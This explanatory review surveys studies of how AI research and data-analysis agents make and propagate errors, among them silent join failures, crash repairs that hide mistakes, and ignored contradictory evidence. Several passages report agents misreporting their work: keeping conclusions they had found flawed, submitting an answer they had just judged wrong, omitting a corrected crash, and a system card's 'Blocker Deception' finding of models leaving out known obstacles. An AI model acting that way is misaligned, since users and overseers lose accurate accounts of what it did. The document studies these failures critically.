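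The program crashed at first because the agent had lined up the latitude weights with the longitudes. The agent fixed this in the numerator, which adds up the weighted squared errors, but still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). The mean squared error was therefore 240 ÷ 121 ≈ 1.98 times too high, and its square root 1.41 times too high. The agent reported an error of 37.9 metres for Aurora instead of about 26.9.

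The half-finished repair made things worse in one respect, because it removed the error message but left a mistake behind. The mistake inflated every forecast's error by the same factor, so the ratios between them were still right, as was the conclusion that Aurora beat HRES. The agent reviewed its own work and found nothing suspicious. Only the absolute figure was wrong, but the task required that figure. A log error of 0.15 would be acceptable in a Fermi estimate, but it was far too large here.

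Testing the agent's function on a forecast that is wrong by exactly one metre everywhere would have exposed the mistake. The function would have returned a root-mean-square error of 1.41 metres instead of the correct value of one metre.

Other runs in the same collection contain larger errors. An agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that cells normally hold 10 to 100 picomolar of free zinc, then built a simulation in which the normal level was 0.46 picomolar. It reported a 1,300-fold rise in free zinc in cancer cells, but the rise would have been 6- to 60-fold from the level it had quoted. An agent using MiniMax-M3 made a tenfold unit error in a battery model and concluded that one form of electrode wear would be detectable only after a loss of 122%, which is impossible. It presented this as a "critical finding" against the published study, although an error in its own code was clearly the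 likelier explanation.

The most common pattern, seen in 660 of the 800 runs, was for the agent to find a serious flaw in its own work and then deliver its conclusion unchanged. One agent claimed that a simple model predicted a building's energy demand with 22.4% less error than a neural network. When it reviewed its work, it wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

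These rates may be too high because the judge was told to find 25 to 40 distinct problems in a typical run and, if an automatic check rejected its report, to list at least five more in the next attempt. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But Fei and colleagues do not report the agreement for each pattern, so the 24% for cascading errors has an unknown margin of error. The individual cases are more reliable, since anyone can redo the arithmetic.

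### Do old mistakes cause new ones?

In all these cases, the error spreads because a later step uses a wrong value. The agent's earlier mistakes also stay in its context, and their presence might make the model more likely to make new ones, even in steps where it could have worked correctly from the value it had.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in the opening experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual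 turns also fell as the task went on.

To find the cause, the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns of the models' histories at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. This is close to the comparison that DeepSynth lacks.

Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so the length of the context did not cause their mistakes. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and making the models bigger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong total is a likely continuation after a string of wrong totals.

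The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right more than to continue a pattern. It may also be because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked on each turn afresh. In models without thinking, deleting old turns reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

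This result is encouraging for research agents built on reasoning models, though it comes from one 2025 model family doing simple addition. Resistance to self-conditioning stops one mistake from leading to more, but someone still has to go back and correct the first one. If the total is 7 too high after the third turn and the model makes no further mistakes, the final total is still 7 too high, even though the model scores perfectly by this measure from the fourth turn on.

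### Going back on a commitment

Correcting an early error may require a research agent to undo more than a number, because once it accepts a claim, it chooses its next searches accordingly, drops alternatives and drafts text around the claim. In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) call this a premature commitment if the evidence was not yet good enough. Their system, published in September, is a layer of software on top of an existing agent, Open Deep Research. It blocks risky commitments and reverses accepted ones when later evidence contradicts them.

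The software keeps a graph of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses, plans and drafts, with links showing which depend on which. Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. The software then scores three things from 0 to 1: how far accepting the claim would rule out rival hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would override, and how much work it would take to undo. The risk is the average of these scores multiplied by the estimated chance that later research would not expose a contradiction. If the risk is above 0.35, the agent has to leave the question open. For example, scores of 0.44, 0.12 and 0.31 average 0.29. If later research has an even chance of exposing a contradiction, the risk is 0.145, so the agent can accept the claim.

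If a reliable source later contradicts an accepted claim strongly enough, the software retracts the claim. It marks the plans and drafts that depended on it as stale and keeps any findings that have independent support.

The researchers tested four models on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On average, the share of reference insights that appeared in the agents' reports rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of the agents' insights that were correct rose by 3.1 points. With GPT-5.4 on DRBench, for instance, the share of reference insights found rose from 36.5% to 40.3%. The extra work made runs 14% longer.

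The effect on commitments was larger. With GPT-4o, later evidence in the same run overturned 31.7% of the claims the plain agent accepted and 13.1% of those accepted under DeepRewind. The advertised reduction of 59.1% matches the pooled result of three GPT-4o experiments that differ only in the agent's starting belief. When the agent started from the least plausible of five candidate beliefs, DeepRewind reduced the share of overturned commitments from 46.4% to 20.2%.

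Most of the system's benefit came from blocking commitments. On DRBench with GPT-4o, the plain agent found 16.2% of the reference insights. Reversing commitments alone raised this to 17.8%, blocking them alone to 19.0%, and doing both to 19.6%. Reversing would help less if a claim had already shaped several searches by the time the contradiction turned up.

Abaskohi and colleagues describe three ways the system fails. It can underestimate how much of the later work will depend on a claim. It can accept a claim too early when the evidence is incomplete but comes from a reliable source. And if the graph lacks a link, a draft that relies on a retracted claim stays in the report. They did not measure how accurate GPT-4o's predictions were, and they chose the best-performing of a few settings, which may make the results look better than they are.

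A more basic limit for numerical estimates is that the system goes back only when the agent finds contrary evidence. Suppose an agent accepts the International Renewable Energy Agency's figure of 4.9 billion tonnes for concrete, a figure that fits cement. If the agent never opens a page with a different figure, the system won't go back, and the study's measure would count the commitment as sound. If the whole estimate is in one program, the agent can easily redo the arithmetic by correcting an input and rerunning the program. It is harder to make up for the searches the agent skipped because it thought the question was settled.

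### Why long calculations can still come out right

Models do well on some long calculations, so errors don't always build up over long chains of work. In a second version of the word-and-number task, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and asked for the sum. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 entries with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six.

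If every entry had to be right, an 80% success rate over 2,176 entries would mean that the model left a mistake uncorrected in only about one entry in ten thousand. Either it makes very few mistakes or it corrects nearly all of them.

On DeepSynth, smolagents using the same model, GPT-5, got only two of the 120 tasks entirely right. A model that can add up two thousand entries is unlikely to fail mainly because it loses track of seven or eight steps.

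A well-defined physics problem also differs from an estimate built on looked-up values because it fixes the quantities and what they mean, so the solver does not have to decide which of two published figures is relevant. It also tends to provide constraints, since the units must balance and the result should often reduce to a known formula in some simple case. A wrong step therefore has a good chance of producing a visible contradiction. In an estimate from looked-up values, the most damaging step may be choosing a figure. Confusing cement with concrete breaks no rule of algebra, so correct arithmetic will carry the error through to the answer.

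Open-ended work can also take many steps, so an early error can affect more of the later ones, though a long run isn't necessarily inaccurate. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged 194 tool calls, 1.7 hours and about $27 per run.

DeepSynth's calculations are harder than addition, so comparing GPT-5's results on the two does not isolate the effect of the inputs. DeepSynth's published scores also stop at GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better. A cleaner test would give one current model the same DeepSynth tasks in three forms: the question alone, the question with the experts' steps, and the question with both the steps and the official tables. If the score rose sharply only with the tables, the model's main weakness would be finding and choosing the inputs. If the score stayed low even with the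 tables, the model would be making mistakes in the calculation itself, and its skill at long sums would not carry over to this kind of work.

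## Why does an agent not see its own intermediate values?

An agent that calculates with code gets back only what its program prints, so it may never see the intermediate value that would reveal a mistake.

### What comes back from a script

When a research agent's script combines two tables, the Python interpreter holds them in its own memory, where they stay after the script ends. The model can predict the tables' contents from the code it wrote, but it has no record of the actual contents.

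Suppose an agent is estimating a city's carbon emissions from electricity over five years. It has found one table of the city's yearly electricity use in gigawatt-hours (GWh) and another of the tonnes of carbon dioxide the grid emitted per GWh. The second table has no row for 2021.

```python
import pandas as pd

use = pd.DataFrame({"year": [2019, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023],
                    "gwh":  [400, 380, 410, 420, 430]})
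factor = pd.DataFrame({"year": [2019, 2020, 2022, 2023],
                       "t_per_gwh": [250, 240, 220, 210]})

both = use.merge(factor, on="year")
print((both.gwh * both.t_per_gwh).sum())
```

The `merge` line performs an inner join, which keeps only the years that appear in both tables. It drops 2021 without a warning, and the script prints 373900. If the grid emitted 230 tonnes per GWh in 2021, the correct total is 468,200 tonnes, so the printed total is 20% too low. It looks plausible to anyone who doesn't already know the city's emissions. The agent will probably present 373,900 tonnes as the total for 2019 to 2023, because that is what the script was supposed to calculate.

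One more line reveals the problem:

```python
print(len(use), len(both), set(use.year) - set(both.year))
```

This prints `5 4 {2021}`, which means the input had five years, the output has four, and 2021 is missing. The agent can now look for the missing factor, or interpolate between the neighbouring years and mention that it did so.

Printing only the number of rows would be a weaker test. If the factor table lacked 2021 but listed 2022 twice, with a provisional and a revised figure, the joined table would still have five rows. A left join keeps every year of electricity use, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. The 2021 row has an empty factor, and pandas, the Python library used here, skips empty values when it sums a column, so the total is still 373,900.

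The size of the error also depends on what the script calculates next. The average of the four remaining years is 93,475 tonnes, only 0.2% below the true five-year average, so the lost row would hardly affect an estimate for a typical year.

Other operations can also fail without raising an error. A filter for `United States` finds nothing in a column that contains `USA`, and the sum of no rows is zero, which may go unnoticed once it is added to a larger total. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) describes a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 stock index for each date in one comma-separated string. A script that took only the first name from each string would produce a normal-looking table that followed one company instead of the whole index. The Grand Canyon program's mistake was in an input, but that program also showed no intermediate values, because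 it printed only the final fraction.

### Why fixing a crash can hide a mistake

Suppose instead that the factor table does include 2021, but the publisher has written it as `2021*` because the figure is provisional. The years in that table are now text, while those in the other table are numbers, so pandas can't join them and the script crashes. The agent reads the error message and applies a common fix, `pd.to_numeric(factor.year, errors="coerce")`, which converts text to numbers and leaves a blank wherever it can't. The script now runs, but `2021*` has become a blank, so the join drops that year and the total is 20% too low again.

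Zhou, Qian and Leung measured the results of repairs like this in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (April 2026). They gave six language models seven tasks in land-surface hydrology, such as comparing a climate model's river flows with measured ones, and ran each task four times per model. In one condition, the models wrote their own Python scripts. In the other, they chose from 24 tools that experts had written and checked, and listed the steps in a short workflow file.

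A silent failure in this study was a run that finished and produced plausible output whose numbers differed from the reference. When a run crashed, the researchers returned the error message to the same model and let it try again, up to three times.

| Outcome (168 runs per condition) | Own scripts, first attempt | Own scripts, after repairs | Vetted tools, first attempt | Vetted tools, after repairs |
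|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obviously wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash or missing output | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

The repairs got 61 of the 111 crashed scripts running, but only six of those were then correct. Another 39 became silent failures, which raised the silent-failure rate from 16% to 39%.

An error message describes only the problem that stopped the script, such as a missing file or a table of the wrong shape. It doesn't show whether a later line uses the wrong units or fails to weight an average by area. Once the crash is fixed, that later line runs and its mistake reaches the result. A repair can also add a new mistake, as the asterisk fix did. After the repairs, the number of runs whose main fault was the method, such as a wrong algorithm or a missing step, rose from 5 to 34. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repairs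 both uncover old mistakes and introduce new ones, but this count doesn't separate the two.

Stronger models were no safer in this respect. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three models that performed best with the vetted tools, accounted for 26 of the 39 crashes that turned into silent failures. Weaker models may have produced fewer partly because they more often failed to get their scripts running at all.

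The silent failures were often reasonable-looking choices. On one task, five of the six AI models averaged daily river flows by month before looking for extremes, which smooths out floods. On another, several converted the climate model's evaporation from millimetres per second to millimetres per day but forgot to convert the observations. The observations were then 86,400 times too small, so subtracting them changed almost nothing, and a map meant to show the climate model's error showed its evaporation instead. Because different AI models made the same choices, comparing their answers would not have exposed these mistakes.

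The scoring was strict, however. Zhou and colleagues used the vetted tools to produce the reference results and counted a run as correct only if its numbers matched exactly. In one silent failure, GPT-5 treated coastal grid cells as if they were all land, which put its averages within 1 to 2% of the reference, an excellent result for a rough estimate. So for many purposes, the gap between 5% and 82% correct on the first attempt overstates the advantage of vetted tools. The rise in silent failures is harder to dismiss because the same rule applied before and after the repairs, although some of the 39 new failures may also have been small errors.

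The vetted tools kept silent failures rare because they handled units, weighting and averaging internally. The model could still connect the tools wrongly, but that usually caused a crash with a helpful error message. When a step failed, the software skipped every step that depended on it, so the failure stayed visible.

All eight silent failures with vetted tools came from one small model, o4-mini. On a 13-step task about water balance, it turned the period 1985–1989 into the list `[1985, 1989]` in all four runs and so analysed two years instead of five. A tool can't detect that the user wanted the years in between. Research agents also often get one-off questions for which nobody has built vetted tools.

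### Lost and duplicated rows in a clinical study

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) found similar faults when it asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce parts of a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, which damages central vision. The published data and code provided reference values. The model had to carry out the analysis in 18 of the 27 runs, and it finished 17 of those.

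For one outcome, the time until a patient's sight reached a good level, the original analysis included 5,978 eyes. In all six runs where the agent planned its own analysis in the Chat or Code version of Claude, it included 5,794, because its scripts used a strict inequality where the original allowed equality and so dropped 184 eyes exactly on the boundary.

You couldn't detect the error from the main result, because the estimated median time was 2.03 to 2.04 years across the completed runs, whether or not they had lost the 184 eyes. Rerunning the analysis didn't help either, because the same mistake occurred in each new run. But when the researchers supplied a more explicit plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes.

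In another run, the agent's program divided each patient's follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. Concordance measures how often a statistical model ranks patients' outcomes in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra rows raised it from 0.749 to 0.867, making the model look better than it was. People are less likely to question an error that improves a result. Printing the number of rows would have exposed this one to a reader who knew roughly how many to expect.

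### Values that disappear between steps

Printing a value doesn't guarantee that the agent will have it later. A model's context has limited room, so long-running agents often cut off long outputs or replace earlier work with a summary. An agent might print `5 4 {2021}`, meaning that it expected five years of data but found four, with 2021 missing, then summarise the step as "five-year emissions: 373,900 tonnes". The summary keeps the wrong total but doesn't mention the missing year.

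An agent that keeps large tables in files to save room, as Chen and Arifuzzaman describe, relies on the small part of each file it chooses to read.

Sub-agents create a similar gap. A lead agent may send a sub-agent to read a file and return only its conclusion. If the sub-agent reads the first fifty rows of a table and reports that the countries are the USA and Canada, the lead agent can't tell whether that list is complete. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that file summaries and sub-agent reports can omit where a fact came from and how much of the source the agent read. This risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often it causes errors.

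A stored value can also go out of date. Many data-analysis agents work in a notebook, where variables stay in the interpreter's memory from one request to the next. Unlike a spreadsheet, a notebook doesn't recalculate results when an input changes. If the agent adds the missing 2021 factor to `factor` but doesn't rerun the join, `both` still has only four rows. Every later line that uses `both` will produce the same error, even though the agent has already corrected its cause.

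*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents keep track of such changes. The benchmark, published in May, has 68 tasks based on public data-analysis notebooks, averaging 33 requests each. Some requests change a definition permanently, some try a different assumption just once, and some return to an earlier version of the analysis. In a task about Netflix's markets, for example, the 18th request changes a cutoff for film length for that question only. The 24th is for scores as they stood after the 12th, before the analysis had applied a penalty.

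Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the five models, with 48.45% of answers correct on average, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.5%. Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Accumulated mistakes may not explain the whole drop, since later requests may be harder.

The researchers had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, label the causes of the wrong answers, and they checked a sample of its labels by hand. Errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's, with the other models in between. In the largest group, called cascade errors, the agent handled the current request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. Using the wrong version of a result was also common. Failing to recall or use earlier information was less common, which suggests that a longer memory alone would not fix most of these failures.

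The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early in it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents increasingly relied on stored results instead of inspecting the data again, which would make early mistakes harder to find.

In a further experiment, the researchers cleared the interpreter's memory once during each task but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild its tables. Later accuracy improved slightly in tasks where the agent had been doing poorly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had been doing well. This is plausible, because clearing the memory removes wrong values along with right ones. But some of the pattern may be luck, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores in the original run, and a task with an unusually low score will tend to score higher on a second attempt even if nothing else changes.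 Repeating the tasks without a reset would show how large that effect is.

A simpler precaution for a numerical estimate is to rerun the whole calculation from the source files before reporting the answer. This removes outdated values, but it repeats any mistake in the script.

### Recording every operation

Yan and colleagues have the best count of how often such mistakes reach the user. They examined DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that already reviews its own work in several rounds, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks (KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep). DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the tasks. In 405 of those (70%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem.

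They sorted these silent errors into five types. An agent could select the wrong data or scope, transform the data incorrectly, miscalculate, deliver the wrong output, or rely on made-up or unsupported data. Wrong scope or selection was the most common, affecting 17.6% of DS-STAR's delivered results, while wrong transformations affected 12.4%. In one example, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so it paired each row in one with every row in the other and delivered a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

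One proposed remedy is RADAR, a layer of software between the agent and its data. Before the analysis begins, RADAR makes a card for each file, recording the file's structure, some typical content and whether RADAR inspected the whole file or only part. The agent then works with the data using eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a query in SQL (a language for querying tables) or submitting an answer. For a query, the agent has to name the input tables and the result. RADAR records the operation along with the result's columns, row count and a sample of its rows.

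These records let RADAR check some operations before they run. It can reject a filter for a value that doesn't exist, for instance, but only if it has a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of distinct non-empty values in the column and L the list that an earlier inspection returned. The list counts as complete when

0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

where τ is the largest number of values the software will list and set(L) is the list without repeats. If the complete list is `USA` and `Canada`, RADAR rejects a filter for `United States` and shows the agent the two real values. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, the filter goes ahead, because `United States` might appear further down.

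RADAR also rejects column names that don't exist and joins between two multi-row tables that don't specify how to match the rows, which would have stopped the 25-row ranking. If a query with a filter or join runs but returns nothing, RADAR reports the values involved and lets the agent decide whether an empty result makes sense. It can repair a failed query by itself and keeps both versions on record, but it discards any repair that draws on different data sources from the original.

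RADAR would allow the join in the emissions example, since an inner join is supposed to drop unmatched rows. It would record that five rows went in and four came out, but the agent would still have to notice the difference. In a similar case in the paper, an inspection revealed the missing year and the agent repaired the analysis. The agent can also run ordinary Python code, which the checks on SQL filters and joins don't cover.

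| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors, out of 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
| Nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| KramaBench score | 0.484 | 0.723 |
| DA-Code score | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| DABStep score | 32.9% | 52.4% |

Both systems used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On KramaBench, the best rival was a different agent, which scored 0.532, while human experts scored 0.768. RADAR also led with GPT-5.6 Luna, scoring 0.738 against the next best system's 0.610. But on DABStep's easy tasks, it scored 80.6%, below DS-STAR's 86.1%.

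The percentages imply that wrong transformations fell from about 120 to about 38, which accounts for roughly 70% of the total reduction in silent errors. Scope and selection errors hardly changed. Software can detect that a join has no matching condition, but it can't determine from the tables whether the user meant calendar or financial years.

The initial evidence from the files mattered at least as much as the checks. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 with the checks and repairs switched off, and to 409 with the checks on but no initial evidence, about as many as DS-STAR made. Even the full system made silent errors in 27% of the tasks. That count covers only runs that scored zero, so it misses mistakes in answers that earned partial credit. The records may still help people audit an agent's calculations afterwards.

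### What the agent sees and leaves out

Printing more values would not solve everything, because agents also fail to act on or report things that are in their context. In the clinical study, the researchers gave the agent a plan with an instruction to leave the number of injections out of a formula, and explained why. Several scripts included it anyway, even though the instruction and the faulty formula were both in the model's context. In three runs, including it lowered the main result, a ratio of how quickly different patients reached good vision, from 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26.

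In another run, the agent's script crashed because it treated patients' eyesight as a set of categories instead of a continuous scale. The agent corrected this and reported the new results without mentioning the crash or the correction. Anyone who later checks the original script will find that it doesn't produce the reported numbers. Fei and colleagues found a worse version of the same problem, in which agents often identified a serious flaw in their own work and then delivered the conclusion unchanged.

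Newer models don't necessarily report such problems more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists this among the system card's main findings and refers to "known obstacles", which means the models had the information and left it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception", which suggests intent, but a careless omission would leave the user equally uninformed.

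In the emissions example, suppose the agent can't download the 2021 factor and uses the 2020 one instead. The total comes to 472,300 tonnes, less than 1% too high, so the substitution is sensible. But unless the agent mentions it, the reader can't tell that one of the five years is based on a guess.

Agents mention more of the problems in their data when explicitly asked about them. Chen and Arifuzzaman measured how often agents did so on a benchmark of data-preparation tasks with hidden problems, such as incomplete coverage or inconsistent units. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned about 74% of the relevant problems in its normal working loop and 90% when the loop asked about them. Its average task score rose by about a quarter. Most of the improvement came from asking before the work began and from fewer formatting failures, while having the agent criticise its work and try again contributed only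 about 6% of it. However, the scoring relied partly on keywords, so an agent could get credit for a standard warning without understanding the problem.

Similarly, in the clinical study, none of the original runs tested a key assumption of the statistical model, but the agent ran diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked for them. But if no script printed a value, the agent can't report it from its context. If a user asks whether the emissions total covers all five years, for example, the agent has to go back to the tables to check.

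## Why do agents accept values that contradict known facts?

Agents often don't compare an intermediate value with anything, even when they can see it. Sometimes they do compare it, find a conflict and use the value anyway.

### Constraints an estimator can use

An estimator usually has several constraints to choose from. Each catches some kinds of error and misses others.

| Constraint | Example of a violation | Catches | Misses |
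|---|---|---|---|
| Units and dimensions | 400 GWh ÷ 250 tonnes per GWh gives 1.6 GWh² per tonne, not tonnes | Dividing instead of multiplying, mixing kilograms with tonnes | The wrong substance in the right unit, or 5 used for 5% |
| Hard bounds | 5.2 million car-owning households out of 4.8 million is a share of 1.08 | Errors large enough to cross the limit | A share of 0.8 that should be 0.4 |
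| Totals and accounting identities | 3.1 million men and 3.4 million women in a population of 6.2 million | Lost or duplicated rows, overlapping categories | A mistake that affects the parts and the total alike, such as the wrong year |
| Per-person or per-unit rates | 60 billion litres of water a day for 2 million people is 30,000 litres each | Confusing thousands with millions | Errors in rates that few people know |
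| A second source | One page gives a country 12 million cars, another 1.2 million | Misprints and misreadings | Errors that both pages copied from the same place |
| A second decomposition | 10 million people × 6 haircuts a year is 60 million, but 2,000 hairdressers × 12 a day × 240 days is 5.8 million | A wrong or missing factor in one of the calculations | A misread question, or a wrong input that both calculations share |

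Units, hard bounds and totals are exact, so a violation proves there is a mistake somewhere. An implausible per-person rate only suggests one, and how strongly depends on what the estimator knows. Someone who knows only that people use between 50 and 400 litres of water a day at home will accept an estimate of 390 litres even when the true figure is 150.

Totals can expose a wrong number even when nobody knows the right one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses this to test the databases that agents query. The number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples, 45 of them from women. If its software ignores the filter for sex, it will count 120 liver samples from women and another 120 from everyone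 else. The counts add up to 240 instead of 120, so at least one is wrong. If the software instead swapped the labels for men and women, the counts would still add up to 120 and the check would miss the error.

Agents don't always use such checks, even when they have built them. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) examined spreadsheet models that agents built of companies' finances. One agent built a sheet of checks that would have printed FAIL five times, but never ran it. Overall, agents recalculated their spreadsheets in only 417 of 1,011 completed runs (41%). Agents that recalculated in less than half of their runs failed the balance check, which tests whether assets equal liabilities plus equity, on 32.2% of tasks, compared with 22.6% for the others. The agents that recalculated more often may also have been better in other ways, so recalculating may not explain the whole gap.

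### Implausible results from an astrophysics agent

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source system of language-model agents for astrophysics and cosmology, on eighteen tasks and looked for physically inconsistent results.

Fourteen tasks asked for a curve calculated with CAMB, a standard cosmology program. A run with no usable output scored zero. Any other run scored P × N, where P measures how close the program's settings were to the reference settings and N measures how closely the curve matched the reference curve. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a run with nearly correct settings (P = 0.9) and a poor curve (N = 0.3) scored 0.27.

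CMBAgent averaged 0.85 with access to CAMB's documentation, but only 0.09 on one task, mainly because most runs left out a setting that affects the scale of the output. The curves from those runs were wrong by a factor of about 100,000, and the agent gave no warning.

The other four tasks were small research projects, with five attempts at each. Here Rawat and Flek compared the agent's estimates with published values and scored each one as

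r = max(0, 1 − |estimate − reference| ÷ 3σ)

where σ is the published uncertainty. An estimate one σ from the reference scores 0.67, and anything three σ or more away scores zero. They also judged whether the results were physically plausible and whether the agent had reported any problems.

One project was to estimate the mass and concentration of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the galaxy's rotation speed. Many combinations of mass and concentration fit such data about equally well. The five runs gave masses from 10 billion to about 8 trillion times that of the Sun, while the published value is about 930 billion. Two runs returned concentrations below 2, which Rawat and Flek consider unphysical. Another returned about 30, the highest value allowed in the calculation, which often means that the limit determined the answer instead of the data. One run mentioned the stretched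 shape of its results, but none included a warning that the values were suspect.

Rawat and Flek's criticism is less fair in a project that used exploding stars to study the expansion of the universe. Those data can't determine the present rate of expansion without a separate measurement of how bright the explosions really are. CMBAgent reported a rate anyway, and its result reflected only the range it had assumed at the start. Rawat and Flek describe this as an unauthorised addition to the task, but their own prompt named the expansion rate as one of two quantities to fit. The agent's real fault was not telling the user that the data couldn't determine the rate.

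In these runs, no agent gave an unprompted warning about its own implausible results. But four projects are too few to show how common this is, and the CAMB tasks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

### What "ignored evidence" means in the 25,000-run study

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) studied agents on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The tasks came from eight areas of science and included simulating molecules and identifying the metals in a solution.

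The researchers report that, in a sample of 626 of the 25,000 run records, agents ignored evidence in 68% and never updated their beliefs in 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled the steps in each record with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgment. In a second pass, it linked related steps, such as a piece of evidence and the judgment that used it. The researchers then searched the linked steps for patterns such as ignored evidence.

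A record counts towards the 68% if it contains at least one piece of evidence that no later step used. The labelling rules treat every tool output as evidence, even a list of files, so an agent that makes more tool calls has more chances to ignore something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the three models and tended to make the most tool calls. It ignored evidence in 81% of its records, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

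The labelling model was also instructed to omit uncertain links, and a missing link can make evidence look unused. Three experts reviewed 25 of the records and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the existing labels, so they may not have caught missing links.

The 71% is also hard to interpret. It is the share of records in which the agent never replaced a hypothesis, but an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to replace it.

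Another of the study's counts is more relevant to estimation. In 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's records, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's, evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectrum. It simulated a candidate's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote that the candidate was therefore wrong, then submitted it as the final answer anyway, explaining that simulations can contain errors.

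An estimator does much the same when it finds that the parts add up to twice the total and blames rough data. But the percentages don't apply directly to estimation, because these agents got much of their evidence from experiments and simulations, whereas a research agent relies mostly on published figures.

### An experiment with a broken baseline

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a conflict that should have been easy to notice. They used agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan machine-learning studies, and Anthropic's Claude Code to write and run the experiments. One study tried to improve Dreamer, a system that learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to choose its actions.

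The agent rewrote Dreamer to serve as a baseline, but its program passed in zeros instead of the rewards Dreamer needed to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below published levels. The agent tested its hypothesis anyway, although a comparison with such a poor baseline was meaningless.

A separate evaluation agent later detected the shortfall and concluded that the experiment was not a valid test. So the system could compare the baseline with published results, but it did so only after running the experiment that depended on that baseline. Trehan and Chopra attempted four complete studies and didn't count failures systematically, so this is a single case.

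### Does the model lack the fact, or fail to use it?

An agent may accept a value that contradicts a known fact for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The model may not know the fact, or may know it but not recall it when it matters. Its training may not have rewarded checking. The agent may also notice the conflict and explain it away.

In the Grand Canyon estimate, asking the model in a new session what share of concrete is cement would have helped show whether it lacked the fact or had failed to use it.

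Missing knowledge explains some failures. Ríos-García and colleagues gave their three models separate tests of the facts and reasoning each area required. Two of the models largely lacked the necessary knowledge in two of the eight areas.

But an agent can understand a method and still get the wrong number. *PRBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks that required reproducing the computed results of published physics papers. Several agents understood the methods moderately well, but the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3, scored only 34% overall. No agent completed a reproduction from start to finish.

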